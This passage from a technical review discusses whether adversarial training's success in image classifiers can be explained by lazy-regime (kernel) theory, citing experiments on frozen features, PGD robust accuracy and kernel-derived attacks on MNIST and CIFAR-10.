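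| Frozen after adversarial training | Adversarial | 81.2 | 57.5 |

At this network size, robustness depended on learned features. Adversarial training with the starting features did no better than guessing among ten classes, while even ordinary training reached 55.5% robust accuracy, slightly more than the standard method, when it used features from a finished adversarial run.

The highest figures should be treated with caution because, as Loo and colleagues point out, PGD was designed to fool standard networks and may be a weaker attack on linearised ones. The 76.2% is especially surprising because the underlying features came from a network that was not robust, and Loo and colleagues offer only speculative explanations for it. In another experiment, they took features from epoch 10 of adversarial training and continued with ordinary training. Robust accuracy was 62.1% with frozen features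 but only 45.0% when the features could change, although the kernel distance was just 0.014. Either very small changes in the kernel matter a great deal, or PGD overestimates the robustness of the frozen model.

The failure at initialisation is harder to dismiss, since a stronger attack could only lower the 6.3%. But it does not show that every starting kernel fails. The infinite-width convolutional network of Fu and Wang also has fixed features, and it reached 30.5% under the same limit of 4/255. The comparison is loose because the architectures and training methods differ, but it suggests that part of the failure in ResNet-18 comes from its finite width or from the optimisation.

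Tsilivis and Kempe provide evidence from networks that really are close to lazy. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with 1,000 and 10,000 neurons in the ordinary way, on MNIST and on the CIFAR-10 classes of cars and aeroplanes. From the infinite-width kernel alone, they computed the perturbation

x̃ = x − y·ρ·sign(∇f_t(x)),

where f_t is the kernel's prediction at training time t and the attacker may change each pixel by ρ. The formula uses the training data but none of the network's weights. It reduced accuracy about as much as an attack with full access to the network, and by the end of training robust accuracy had fallen to zero. They subtracted the network's starting output before these measurements, so the random starting function cannot be the main cause. The fit that ordinary lazy training selects is itself fragile.

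They also split the kernel's exact fit into one component per eigenvector and kept only the most robust components. For two classes this gave some robustness, but on the ten MNIST digits they could not combine useful accuracy with robustness. This rules out a simple way of repairing the fit, but other combinations of the same fixed features might still work, and adversarial training could in principle find them.

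Attacks computed from the starting kernel also stop working once the network's features change. Loo and colleagues found that such attacks did not transfer at all to fully trained ResNets. The weaknesses of a lazy network are therefore a poor guide to those of a network that has learned its features.

### Using an existence theorem to explain practice

A theorem proving that a robust network exists near initialisation shows that fixed random features do not prevent a robust fit if the network is wide enough. It would explain why adversarial training succeeds in practice if real networks roughly kept those features, but the measured image classifiers did not. The evidence against this explanation is weaker for easy tasks, such as distinguishing two MNIST digits, where networks became robust once their neurons could move about 25/√m from initialisation.

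All of this is consistent with the theorems, because ResNet-18 is far narrower than they require. A much wider network, suitably scaled, could stay lazy and fit its training data robustly, but that would not show that narrower networks become robust for the same reason.

The convergence argument may be more useful than the existence result it was built on. Once the kernel has settled, a regret bound could start from the learned weights instead of the random ones, provided there is a robust reference network near them. Tsilivis and Kempe tried the corresponding experiment by linearising a network after 0, 25 or 50 epochs of adversarial training and continuing to train it. Training did not collapse, but progress stalled, and the gap between ordinary and robust accuracy was larger the earlier they linearised. Later starting points therefore seem better, although the linearised network does not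 fully reproduce the real one.

To prove that such a reference network exists, a theory has to describe what the network learns in the early epochs, which depends on the data. Allen-Zhu and Li can do this because their inputs have a known dictionary, and in their model adversarial training cleans up features that ordinary training has found. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) uses a different model, in which a class has more than one feature and some images contain only one of them. In that model, adversarial training is more likely than ordinary training to miss a feature altogether, and the network then fails on images that contain only that feature. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* also calls for theory beyond the lazy regime, but no such theory yet covers natural images.
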